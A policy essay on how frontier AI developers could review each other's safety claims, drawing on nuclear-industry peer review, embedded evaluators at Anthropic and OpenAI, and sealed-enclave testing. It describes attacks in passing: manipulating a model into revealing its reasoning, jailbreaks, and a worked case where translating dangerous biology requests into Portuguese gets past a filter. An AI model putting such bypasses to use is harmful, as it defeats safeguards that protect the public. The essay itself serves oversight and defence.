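The attacks have continued. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an operation that began by early July and tried to extract the model's private reasoning, the working it does before it answers. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing this reasoning.

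Antitrust law still complicates this sharing. A can tell B that a group of accounts looks fraudulent, and B can decide for itself whether to block them. But if A, B and C agree to refuse service to a company, they may be organizing a boycott, which the 2015 Act does not protect. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what developers may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

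Distillation can give a copied model dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, so developers have a safety reason to fight it. But they would want to stop competitors from copying their models even if the copies were safe. Their cooperation on distillation is therefore weak evidence that they would share information when safety and profit conflict.

### The AI-ISAC that has not arrived

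In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed that the Department of Homeland Security lead a new information-sharing center for AI, known as the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. It would pass AI threat information to developers and to operators of services such as power and water. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) also recommends an AI-ISAC, so that developers and national security agencies can warn each other about attempts to plant hidden behavior in models.

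The AI-ISAC does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. In February, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the department's cybersecurity agency, said a draft memo was still going through the government and that there was no timeline. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quoted him calling it "pre-decisional". Andersen wanted to avoid a government center that ran parallel to the industry's own efforts, according to CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*.

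Since then, the government has built something similar for software vulnerabilities. An executive order in June called for a clearinghouse to find and fix them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy* compares this proposal to the AI-ISAC. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share vulnerabilities that advanced models had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That group deals with flaws in ordinary software, so a warning that A's biology filter fails in Portuguese would not belong there.

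The agency that was supposed to help create the AI-ISAC has also lost influence. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found it missing from public discussions of the administration's AI task force, and Daniel says that cuts to its staff and budget have already led to fewer alerts. CNAS (2026) notes that the administration's plans for sharing AI threats rely on the 2015 Act. An AI-ISAC that opened this winter could lose its legal basis within weeks.

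Some supporters want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure first. AI is not among the 16 sectors with that status, which brings free security services and tailored threat intelligence, according to Johnson (2026) in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. But an industry does not need the designation to set up an ISAC. Space companies have one even though space is not a designated sector, and Visner (2026) testified to Congress on its behalf in April. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than create new ones. He has an interest in that answer because he runs one of them, but he is probably right that developers will send warnings sooner to people they already know.

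### Whether a center could become peer review

A threat-sharing center would make peer review easier to start. Its members have already agreed on confidentiality terms, and their lawyers have discussed antitrust. Safety staff at one developer know whom to call at another and have some idea whether that developer keeps its promises. A reviewer could also use the Forum's test datasets immediately. Members that share information about capabilities of concern have begun to reveal evidence about their own models, which is closer to peer review than sharing a list of suspicious accounts.

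The financial sector offers an encouraging precedent, because a group of competitors that began by exchanging warnings later supported a body that checks whether its members are prepared. After joint exercises showed that a cyberattack could destroy a bank's account records, the industry created Sheltered Harbor in 2015 as a subsidiary of FS-ISAC. Sheltered Harbor sets a standard for protected backups of customers' accounts and certifies firms that meet it, with an independent audit.

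But Sheltered Harbor is a separate organization with a narrow standard, and FS-ISAC still does not grade its members' security. It can leave that to government examiners, who inspect banks and can order them to fix problems. Nobody has that role for frontier AI, so a centre for developers could not do the same.

Members also report outside threats more readily than their own failings. A loses little by reporting that a Chinese company created thousands of fake accounts, and may even gain public sympathy. Reporting that its biology filter failed for nine days could bring lawsuits, an investigation and bad publicity. Success in sharing the first kind of report is therefore little evidence that A would make the second.

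Using the centre to judge members as well could damage the sharing that already works. If developer B could use developer A's warnings as evidence in a critical review, A would send fewer of them. The Forum's agreement bars members from using warnings that way. A centre that depends on members' dues would also find it hard to criticise its largest members, because they could leave.

On balance, the center should keep circulating warnings and let a separate body conduct reviews, though the two could share some material. If B sends the center a new jailbreak, the center could test it on every member's released models before circulating it, and record which ones resisted. If A's model resisted 18 of the last 20 jailbreaks before A had heard of them, that would be much better evidence for A's claim than resisting all 20 after A had time to patch them. It would not measure A's true failure rate,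 because members do not submit a random sample of attacks, and B might choose jailbreaks that its own model already resists.

The centre would give these results only to the developer concerned, and A could show them to its reviewers. The members would have to amend their agreement to allow this, because the results would reveal jailbreaks that B had supplied for other purposes. Even this small change would require A to accept that the centre was tracking its performance, so the members should try it first with old jailbreaks that every developer has already fixed.

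## Sending confidential reviewers inside a company

The American nuclear industry has a separate body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), that has reviewed its members in confidence for more than 40 years. INPO sends teams, drawn partly from other operators, to spend about two weeks inside a plant and tell its managers what they are doing badly. It is the closest working model for peer review among AI developers.

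### How INPO reviews a plant

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake but caught it in time. Nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

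A team of about 20 people visits each plant roughly every two years. INPO's permanent staff lead the team, and several members come from other companies' plants, where they work in jobs such as shift supervisor or maintenance manager. The team studies the plant's records before arriving. On site they watch operators in the control room and the training simulator, follow repair crews, look at equipment, and interview staff, from technicians to the plant manager. INPO compares what they see with its own written standards, which are meant to be well above the legal minimum.

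The reviewers discuss their observations with the plant's staff during the visit, so the staff can correct factual errors before the findings are final. At the exit meeting, the team presents its main findings to the plant's managers and usually to the company's chief executive. The company then receives a confidential report listing strengths and areas for improvement. It replies with a plan, and the next review team checks whether the company carried it out.

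INPO also rates each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO's president reveals the ratings to the chief executives at a closed session of their annual conference. An executive with a poorly rated plant has to sit among peers who know the rating and know that an accident at that plant could hurt them all. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, also requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

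Unlike most arrangements between rivals, INPO's addresses what happens after a bad finding. The public never sees the report, but the plant's managers, their boss, their boss's peers and their insurer all have a reason to care about it.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted this pressure for years and did little about the repeated criticism INPO's reviewers made of the plant during the 1980s. On March 31, 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

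The company proposed to fix the problem mostly by retraining and replacing operators. But in January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a scathing letter that blamed senior management and called for major changes in how it was run. The company's chairman and president both left within months. The NRC did not allow the plant to restart until April 1989.

INPO was not the only source of pressure on the company to change its leadership. The plant was already shut, the company was paying for replacement electricity, and it could not earn anything from its reactors until the NRC was satisfied. INPO had made similar criticisms while the plant was running, and they had much less effect. Peach Bottom is good evidence that peers can diagnose a failing management more bluntly than a regulator might, but weaker evidence that a company will listen to them if nobody can close it down.

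### Davis-Besse

INPO's most embarrassing miss came at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the early warning in 1977. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid, which was more than six inches thick. At the bottom of the hole, only a steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

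The acid had been corroding the lid for years while INPO continued its regular reviews. Rust-colored deposits had built up on the lid, and by late 2001 workers were changing clogged air filters every day or two instead of about once a month. INPO's teams did not connect these signs. Neither did the NRC, which had inspectors stationed at the plant and had agreed to let it run a few weeks longer than the agency first wanted before the lid's nozzles were inspected. The owner, FirstEnergy, later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that its employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition.

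INPO responded by telling its members to examine closely whether they were putting production ahead of safety, and in 2004 it published principles for a strong safety culture. Those steps were sensible, but the reviewers also missed the hole for a simpler reason. A team that spends two weeks watching people work will notice a sloppy control room more easily than a hole under insulation.

For A's biology review, the equivalent of the clogged filters might be a slow rise in borderline requests that staff have to check by hand. Reviewers will not see this in a demonstration, so they should ask for at least a year of routine records. They should also choose for themselves which weeks to read, since a company that is hiding something would pick weeks that don't show it.

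### Keeping reports from the public

INPO's members speak frankly because they expect the reports to stay secret, but a records request put that expectation in doubt for eight years. INPO had voluntarily given the NRC its reports on significant events at plants, on the condition that the agency would not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an antinuclear group, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts confidential "commercial or financial information" obtained from a private source, and the dispute was about what "confidential" meant.

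Under a test from 1974, the agency had to show that disclosure would probably make it harder to obtain such information in future or cause the source substantial competitive harm. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., kept that test for information that companies are required to submit but adopted an easier one for information they volunteer, which is confidential if the source would not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not release its reports, so it won. The court said it did not matter that the NRC could have ordered plants to hand over the same information, because the NRC had not done so.

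Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented, objecting that the new test left no independent check on whether a company's custom of secrecy was reasonable. The objection is fair for safety information in particular, because an industry could make nearly anything exempt by never publishing it.

Later law has mostly moved further toward INPO's position. In *Food Marketing Institute v Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, even for information the government demands. Commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court left open whether that promise is necessary, so a cautious developer should get one in writing before it shares anything.

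Since 2016, however, Congress has let agencies withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids the release. A federal appeals court in New York held in *Seife v FDA* (2022) that for this exemption the agency must foresee harm to the source's commercial or financial interests. A developer that wants its review kept private should therefore explain how a rival could use it, because saying that it never publishes such reviews may no longer be enough.

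The Act applies only to records held by federal agencies. It does not let an agency withhold anything from Congress, and it does not address subpoenas in a lawsuit. INPO limits the risk for its plant reviews by letting NRC staff read the reports without keeping copies, so there is usually no agency record to request. An AI review body could do the same with a regulator, which would then know the reviewers' findings without the public seeing them.

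### Why nuclear operators agreed to this

Nuclear operators had three reasons to cooperate that AI developers lack or have only in part.

When INPO started, most nuclear utilities did not compete for customers, because each had a monopoly in its own territory and sold electricity at regulated prices. Some states have since opened their markets, but customers cannot tell one plant's electricity from another's, and a better way to maintain valves does not win a utility any contracts. INPO hopes that visiting peers will take good ideas home, but if a reviewer from AI developer B takes home developer A's filter design, A has lost something it can sell.

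Nuclear operators also shared the cost of any accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every operator has to contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor at the level set in 2023. Public reaction would probably have cost them more, since a second meltdown might have closed plants across the country. AI developers share some risk too, because a serious failure at one could bring strict new rules for all of them. But it could also send that developer's customers to its rivals, and no law makes those rivals pay for its mistakes.

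Finally, the plants INPO reviewed also answered to the NRC, which licenses plants, keeps inspectors at them and can shut them down. Managers who ignored INPO knew that the NRC might later issue an order about the same problem. No agency has comparable power over frontier models.

The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute like INPO, but recognized that oil companies compete and worry about their proprietary technology in a way that nuclear operators do not. It also wanted the institute kept separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby. In 2011 the companies set up a Center for Offshore Safety inside the lobby. The center relies on outside auditors to check members' safety management systems, so the version of the model adopted by these competing companies is closer to auditing than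 to peer review.

### METR inside Anthropic

AI developers have also invited in outsiders instead of rivals. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company, close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator that the FTC inquiry also covers. Anthropic wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and no equity in the company they assess. It is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

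Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first assessment at Anthropic, an estimate of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

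METR spent about 28 person-weeks on a single question. An INPO team of 20 spends about 40 person-weeks on site but has to cover a whole plant, so METR had more time to follow up an odd result.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%.

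Little evidence has been published on this practice. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators said they could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these details because they were confidential and could speed up its rivals. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

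That right lets readers know when a conclusion rests mostly on hidden evidence, which they would have to guess from an ordinary redacted report. They can then give the conclusion less weight, or at least treat it as METR's judgment rather than something anyone can check.

METR also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report, using a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed with Anthropic on one point, because it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Public disagreement with the host on such an important question is a good sign of independence.

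On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, because the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and said the company was still assessing the trade-off.

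Anthropic may well be right that the details would help its rivals. INPO also keeps its reports from the public, but the NRC can read them. If the METR staff who wrote the assessment are the only people outside Anthropic who have seen the evidence, nobody with the power to act on it can check their judgment. A developer could let officials read the full version on its premises without taking copies, which would still keep most of the sensitive details secret.

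### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged similar access in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Three of them are Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyzes the inner workings of models. The fourth, METR, now has agreements with both rivals.

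Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of OpenAI's description of the work, and the assessors have published terms of their own:

| Assessor | Access | Subject | Main limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | AI's effect on Anthropic's research; reviews of its risk reports | Anthropic may redact any nonpublic information |
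| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; what employees say needs confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |
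| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most precise about the conditions of access. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI vets, can read many transcripts from training and testing. They can also read the models' raw reasoning, including that of at least one model OpenAI uses only internally. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, so strictly speaking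 it is not an embedded assessor.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree over access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. This is the best feature of the agreement, because the committee can overrule management. But its members still belong to the organization under review, and none of the terms Transluce lists would let it delay a model or take an unredacted finding to a regulator.

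The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is harder to defend. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding on the grounds that some of the worst risks appear long before release. For example, testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its testers, the committee will learn about it, but the public won't, at least until OpenAI releases that model.

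Apollo negotiated a different restriction. It may not publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavorable. Evidence will often be both, such as an internal memo about a failed safeguard, and OpenAI initially chooses which reason to give.

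Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the deal. The access also goes well beyond the usual outside test. Apollo Research noted in September that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Six people working full-time for four months would provide about 100 person-weeks of work.

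METR and Transluce take no money from OpenAI for this work, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges accepting model access and free use from several developers. Anyone relying on a report from Apollo or Goodfire should check who paid for it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which counts in favor of its independence, but an assessor that might one day be for sale has a reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer.

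Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than he had promised. Both criticisms are right about access, but OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on publication. Anthropic gave METR far more freedom to look than OpenAI gave its assessors, then redacted most of the best evidence. OpenAI's assessors have yet to publish, so nobody knows how OpenAI will use its own right to redact.

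Neither company has let these evaluators examine a biology safeguard like A's. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and the safeguards used during training and internal use. SecureBio's work for Anthropic may be closer to such a review, since SecureBio specializes in biology.

### Tests inside a sealed computer

A developer has to trust embedded assessors with whatever they see. For some questions, the developer and reviewer can remove most of the need for that trust by running the test inside a secure enclave. This is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it while the test runs.

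B has 300 dangerous biology requests that it does not want A to see, because A could tune its filter to them. A has a model and a filter that it does not want B to see. The test would work like this:

1. A and B agree on a small program that sends the requests to the model, grades the answers and reports only how many the safeguards blocked. Both inspect its code.
2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and issues a signed fingerprint of it, known as an attestation. If anyone has altered even one line, the fingerprint will not match.
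3. A and B each check the fingerprint. Only then does A send the keys to its encrypted model and filter, and B the key to its encrypted requests.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

A learns nothing about the requests, and the score is all B learns about the model. Secure multiparty computation could do this without special hardware, but it is far too slow for a large model.

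In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype called Attestable Audits and used it to run standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that turning on the sealed mode of Nvidia's H100, the kind of chip that runs most large models, slowed most typical requests by less than 7%. The largest model they tried lost almost no speed, because most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it enters and leaves the chip, and a large model spends relatively more of its time calculating. At 7%, a ten-hour test would take about 42 minutes longer.

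Running costs are therefore a minor obstacle. The engineering is a bigger one, because a frontier model runs on many chips and the connections between them need protection too. A would also have to adapt its filter to run inside the enclave, which could easily take longer than the test.

The attestation proves which program ran, but not that A supplied the same model and filter that its customers use. A could load a stricter filter for that run. To prevent this, A would have to publish a fingerprint of the system it sells, and somebody would have to check now and then that customers were getting that system.

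Physical attacks are a bigger concern here than in ordinary cloud computing, because A has physical access to the server if the test runs in its own data center. In October 2025, American researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with such access reads a server's memory traffic using equipment that costs less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from sealed environments on Intel and AMD processors, and could use those keys to fake attestations involving Nvidia's chips as well. It would be much safer to run the test on a computer in a building that neither A nor B controls.

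Even with a perfect enclave, B learns only the results of the tests it thought to run. If the score is 291 out of 300, B will want to read the nine dangerous answers, but the program will have erased them unless the two firms agreed otherwise. They could agree to release failures to a neutral expert. Sealed tests suit repeated checks, such as running the same secret requests after every update, but they are a poor substitute for reviewers who can follow up on a suspicion by searching the company's files.

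### Whether assessors can stand in for peers

Outside assessors are probably better qualified than a rival's employees on some subjects. METR has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers since 2023, a wider range than most people at any one developer see from the inside. Evaluators also do not sell a competing model, so A has less to fear from what they remember.

Few outside assessors have run a safeguard for a mass-market product, so, like the academics on a clean team, they may miss what B's engineers would notice. INPO deals with this by adding peers to teams led by its permanent staff, which it can do because the peers' employers don't compete with the plant for customers. AI developers could instead give the outside assessors access and let rivals' specialists suggest questions without having access themselves, as with a clean team.

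Assessors also have few agreed standards. INPO's reviewers can compare a plant with detailed written criteria that the industry has refined for decades. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that developers rarely make claims precise enough to verify. An assessor's conclusion on such questions is therefore largely expert judgment. This makes the redactions more damaging, because other experts cannot tell whether they would have judged the same evidence differently. A's biology claim is easier to assess, because people can at least agree on what counts as a dangerous answer.

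Assessors could also carry lessons from one developer to another. METR is already well placed to do this because it has tested systems at two rivals, and whoever plans its next exercise of this kind will know both companies' weak spots. METR's *Updates* describe how one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with someone from Redwood Research, that also found new vulnerabilities.

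METR has also tried a more formal version. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of nonpublic information. METR wrote a private report for each developer. After the developers approved what it could disclose, METR published a single report covering all four. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone is about to release a model, which makes it the closest thing in AI to INPO's cycle. Unlike INPO's cycle, it has no rating, no meeting of chief executives and no insurer, and each developer can keep embarrassing facts about itself out of the public report.

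An organization that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its infrastructure and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Keeping sensitive files on the developers' own machines, as the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements largely do, limits what attackers could steal from an assessor.

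A confidentiality agreement does not limit what assessors remember, so they could still carry a lesson from one developer to another. For example, an assessor might find that developer A's filter fails in Portuguese. Its agreement with A will almost certainly forbid it to tell developer B, but it can test B's filter in Portuguese the following month without breaking that agreement. If the filter fails, B will fix it without hearing about A.

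B might still guess the flaw from what the assessor tests. If an assessor who has just come from A spends a day on Portuguese, B's engineers can infer that A's model has a flaw in that language and try the same requests on it. The assessor can make this much harder by using one checklist for every developer and adding each new test in a batch with others, so that B sees 40 languages and can't tell which one revealed the flaw. Before testing B, the assessor should also return to A and confirm that the flaw is fixed.

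## Putting together a peer review for frontier AI developers

Embedded assessors could judge A's filter design, but they would be a slow way to warn B about a new jailbreak. A peer review needs several channels to check A's biology claim properly. A single intermediary, called a review body here, could carry out most of the review. It might be a small nonprofit with a director, a neutral lawyer and a list of outside reviewers who do not work for any developer. The neutral record-keeper and the threat-sharing center should stay separate from it, because developers would tell them less if the same people also graded their safeguards.

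### Which channel suits which information

| Information | Channel | Who may see it | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's safety framework | Publication | Anyone | Everything except redactions the law allows |
| New jailbreaks | Threat-sharing center | Safeguards and security staff at each member | The technique, for defense only |
| Results of rivals' attacks on released models | Direct exchange under an NDA | Named safety staff at A, B and C | Findings, once A has had time to fix them |
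| Test results for unreleased models | Embedded assessors | The assessors and the neutral lawyer | A judgment on the claim, with no launch date |
| Test methods, filter design and incident files | Clean team, on A's computers | Two or three outside reviewers | Whether they support the claim |
| B's secret test requests | Sealed computer | Nobody during the test; a neutral biologist reads any dangerous answers | The score |
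| Near misses | Neutral record-keeper | Its analysts | A lesson that does not identify A |
| Miss rates and repair times | Aggregator | The aggregator alone | Combined figures from at least five developers |
| Training records | Embedded assessors | The assessors, for records the claim depends on | Whether A removed the data it says it removed |
| Model weights | None | A | Nothing; reviewers query the model instead |
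| Prices and launch dates | None | A | Nothing; the neutral lawyer sets a deadline for the review |

Two channels that are each safe alone can expose A when combined. Suppose five developers pool their repair times, and the average rises from 3 days to 7 in the quarter when A is under review. The total has risen by 5 × 4 = 20 days, so if B assumes that the other developers' times did not change, it can estimate that A took about 23 days. The neutral lawyer should therefore keep a list of everything released through any channel and check each new release against it. In this case, the aggregator could wait and publish a yearly figure.

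### Following one finding for 90 days

Suppose the review body sends six people to check A's claim that its safeguards block nearly all dangerous biology requests. Two read A's records, and four try to get past the safeguards. An engineer at B has suggested asking whether A tested translated requests. The two reading the records find that A tested only in English, so the other four translate 300 dangerous requests into Portuguese.

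The model refuses 240 of the requests and answers 60 when the filter is off. The filter still lets 21 answers through, compared with none in English.

| | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The full finding and a few sample requests | The result of a retest | The final report |
| B and C | Nothing | How their own released models did on a similar test, and a general lesson | A short report on A |
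| Government | A confidential notice | The full finding, if A has not fixed the flaw | The final report |
| Public | Nothing | Nothing | The verdict, with redactions |

On day 1, the review body phones A's head of safeguards and an executive with the authority to change the product. It gives them perhaps 15 of the 300 requests, because A might otherwise tune the filter to the full list. A could immediately block all Portuguese questions about dangerous biology while its engineers work on a proper fix. This would block legitimate questions from many Brazilian biology students, but it could be in place within hours.

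B and C hear nothing yet. They know A is under review, so even a vague warning about translation would reveal the flaw. But their own filters may have the same problem. Once A has fixed its filter, or after a week if it hasn't, the review body should test B's and C's released models in 40 languages, with Portuguese somewhere in the middle. Each developer learns only its own results.

By day 30, the team has retested A with 300 new Portuguese requests. If A blocks all of them, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, but the flaw the team found is probably gone. The record-keeper then advises every developer, including those outside the arrangement, to retest their filters in each language they support.

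On day 90, B and C receive a report of a page or two. It says that the evidence did not support A's claim for some requests in languages other than English, and it says whether A has fixed the problem. It does not describe the filter or include any of the requests. The public version says much the same and lists what the neutral lawyer removed and why. If A has not fixed the flaw, neither version names the languages affected.

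### If A disputes the finding or ignores it

Developer A could reasonably say that its safeguards blocked "nearly all" of the 300 requests, since its model refused 240 and its filter stopped another 39, for a total of 279, or 93%. However, if each attempt had a 7% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.93^10) of getting through at least once.

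The two sides could avoid most of this argument by putting a number on the claim before the review starts, such as 99% in every language A supports. They would still disagree about some answers. A might say that 9 of the 21 contained nothing that isn't in a textbook, which would raise its score to 96%. A panel of three should settle such disputes within two weeks. A and the review body could each choose one member, and those two could choose a chair with no ties to any developer. A should keep its temporary block in place until the panel decides. It can also attach a reply to the final report.

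If A does nothing, the review body still publishes on day 90, and it withdraws A's permission to mention the review in marketing. Most of the remaining pressure on A comes from outside the review body. A risks action by a state or the FTC if it repeats its claim, or if it breaks a promise in its framework to delay a release over such a flaw.

B and C have to be more careful. Each may decide alone to strengthen its filter or slow its own work, and an article in Lawfare notes that such independent decisions raise little antitrust concern. They should not discuss with each other whether to stop doing business with A, and their sales teams should not receive the short report before everyone else.

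A developer may well refuse to join on these terms, because it would give up control over when bad news comes out in exchange for a credible endorsement when the news is good. The terms will attract developers that expect to pass, so the first few results would probably make the industry look better than it is.

### Money and appointments

A reviewer that depends on one developer's money has a reason to be lenient with that developer. The developers should instead pay into a common fund, with shares based on their revenue, and commit to several years of funding at a time. Suppose the review body costs $10 million a year and no developer may pay more than 25%. If a developer stops paying after a harsh report, the body loses at most $2.5 million a year, so a $5 million reserve would cover the loss for two years. Philanthropists could provide the reserve, as long as they do not own large stakes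 in a developer.

Most of the board should have no ties to any developer. The developers will probably have to choose the first members, since nobody else can, but after that the independent members should fill vacancies themselves. A director should be hard to fire during a review. Otherwise A could respond to the Portuguese finding by telling B and C that the body needs new leadership, and they might agree if their own reviews are next.

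### Rivals' staff, lawyers and redactions

B's engineers are useful for thinking of questions like the one about translation, but they should not decide whether A passes. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at a company that made boiler safety devices also helped lead the society's boiler subcommittee. He helped arrange an official letter that cast doubt on a new competitor's device, and his company's salespeople used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law. If B's staff helped write a harsh verdict on A, the review body could face a similar suit.

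An antitrust lawyer should approve the agenda for any meeting between people from two or more developers, and should attend it. In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said his team discussed AI companies' information-sharing "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly, even about security. A lawyer working for the review body could ease some of the in-house lawyers' concern by giving everyone the same list of permitted topics.

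Having a lawyer in every meeting would make engineers more guarded and slow the review down. Reviewers who don't work for any developer can read a developer's files without a lawyer present, because no competitor is involved.

A should have ten working days to propose cuts to the public version. The neutral lawyer decides on trade secrets, but someone with biosecurity training should decide on details that could help an attacker, since few lawyers can tell which line of a protocol is dangerous. If A misses the deadline, it can no longer object on commercial grounds. The biosecurity cuts still go ahead, because those details would be just as dangerous to publish.

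### Small and foreign developers

A startup with 40 employees cannot spare a lawyer for a month to negotiate access terms. Just Security suggests that legal uncertainty may be an even greater barrier for small firms than for large ones. Small firms should be able to sign a standard contract, pay very little and send a few questions without first agreeing to a full review. They should get the general lessons free even if they never join.

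Developers of open-weight models need a different kind of review. A's filter runs on A's own computers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter. If every developer had to have a filter like A's, all open-weight developers would automatically fail. They should make claims that suit their products, for example that the model lacks dangerous knowledge and that nobody can easily restore that knowledge, and reviewers should test those claims.

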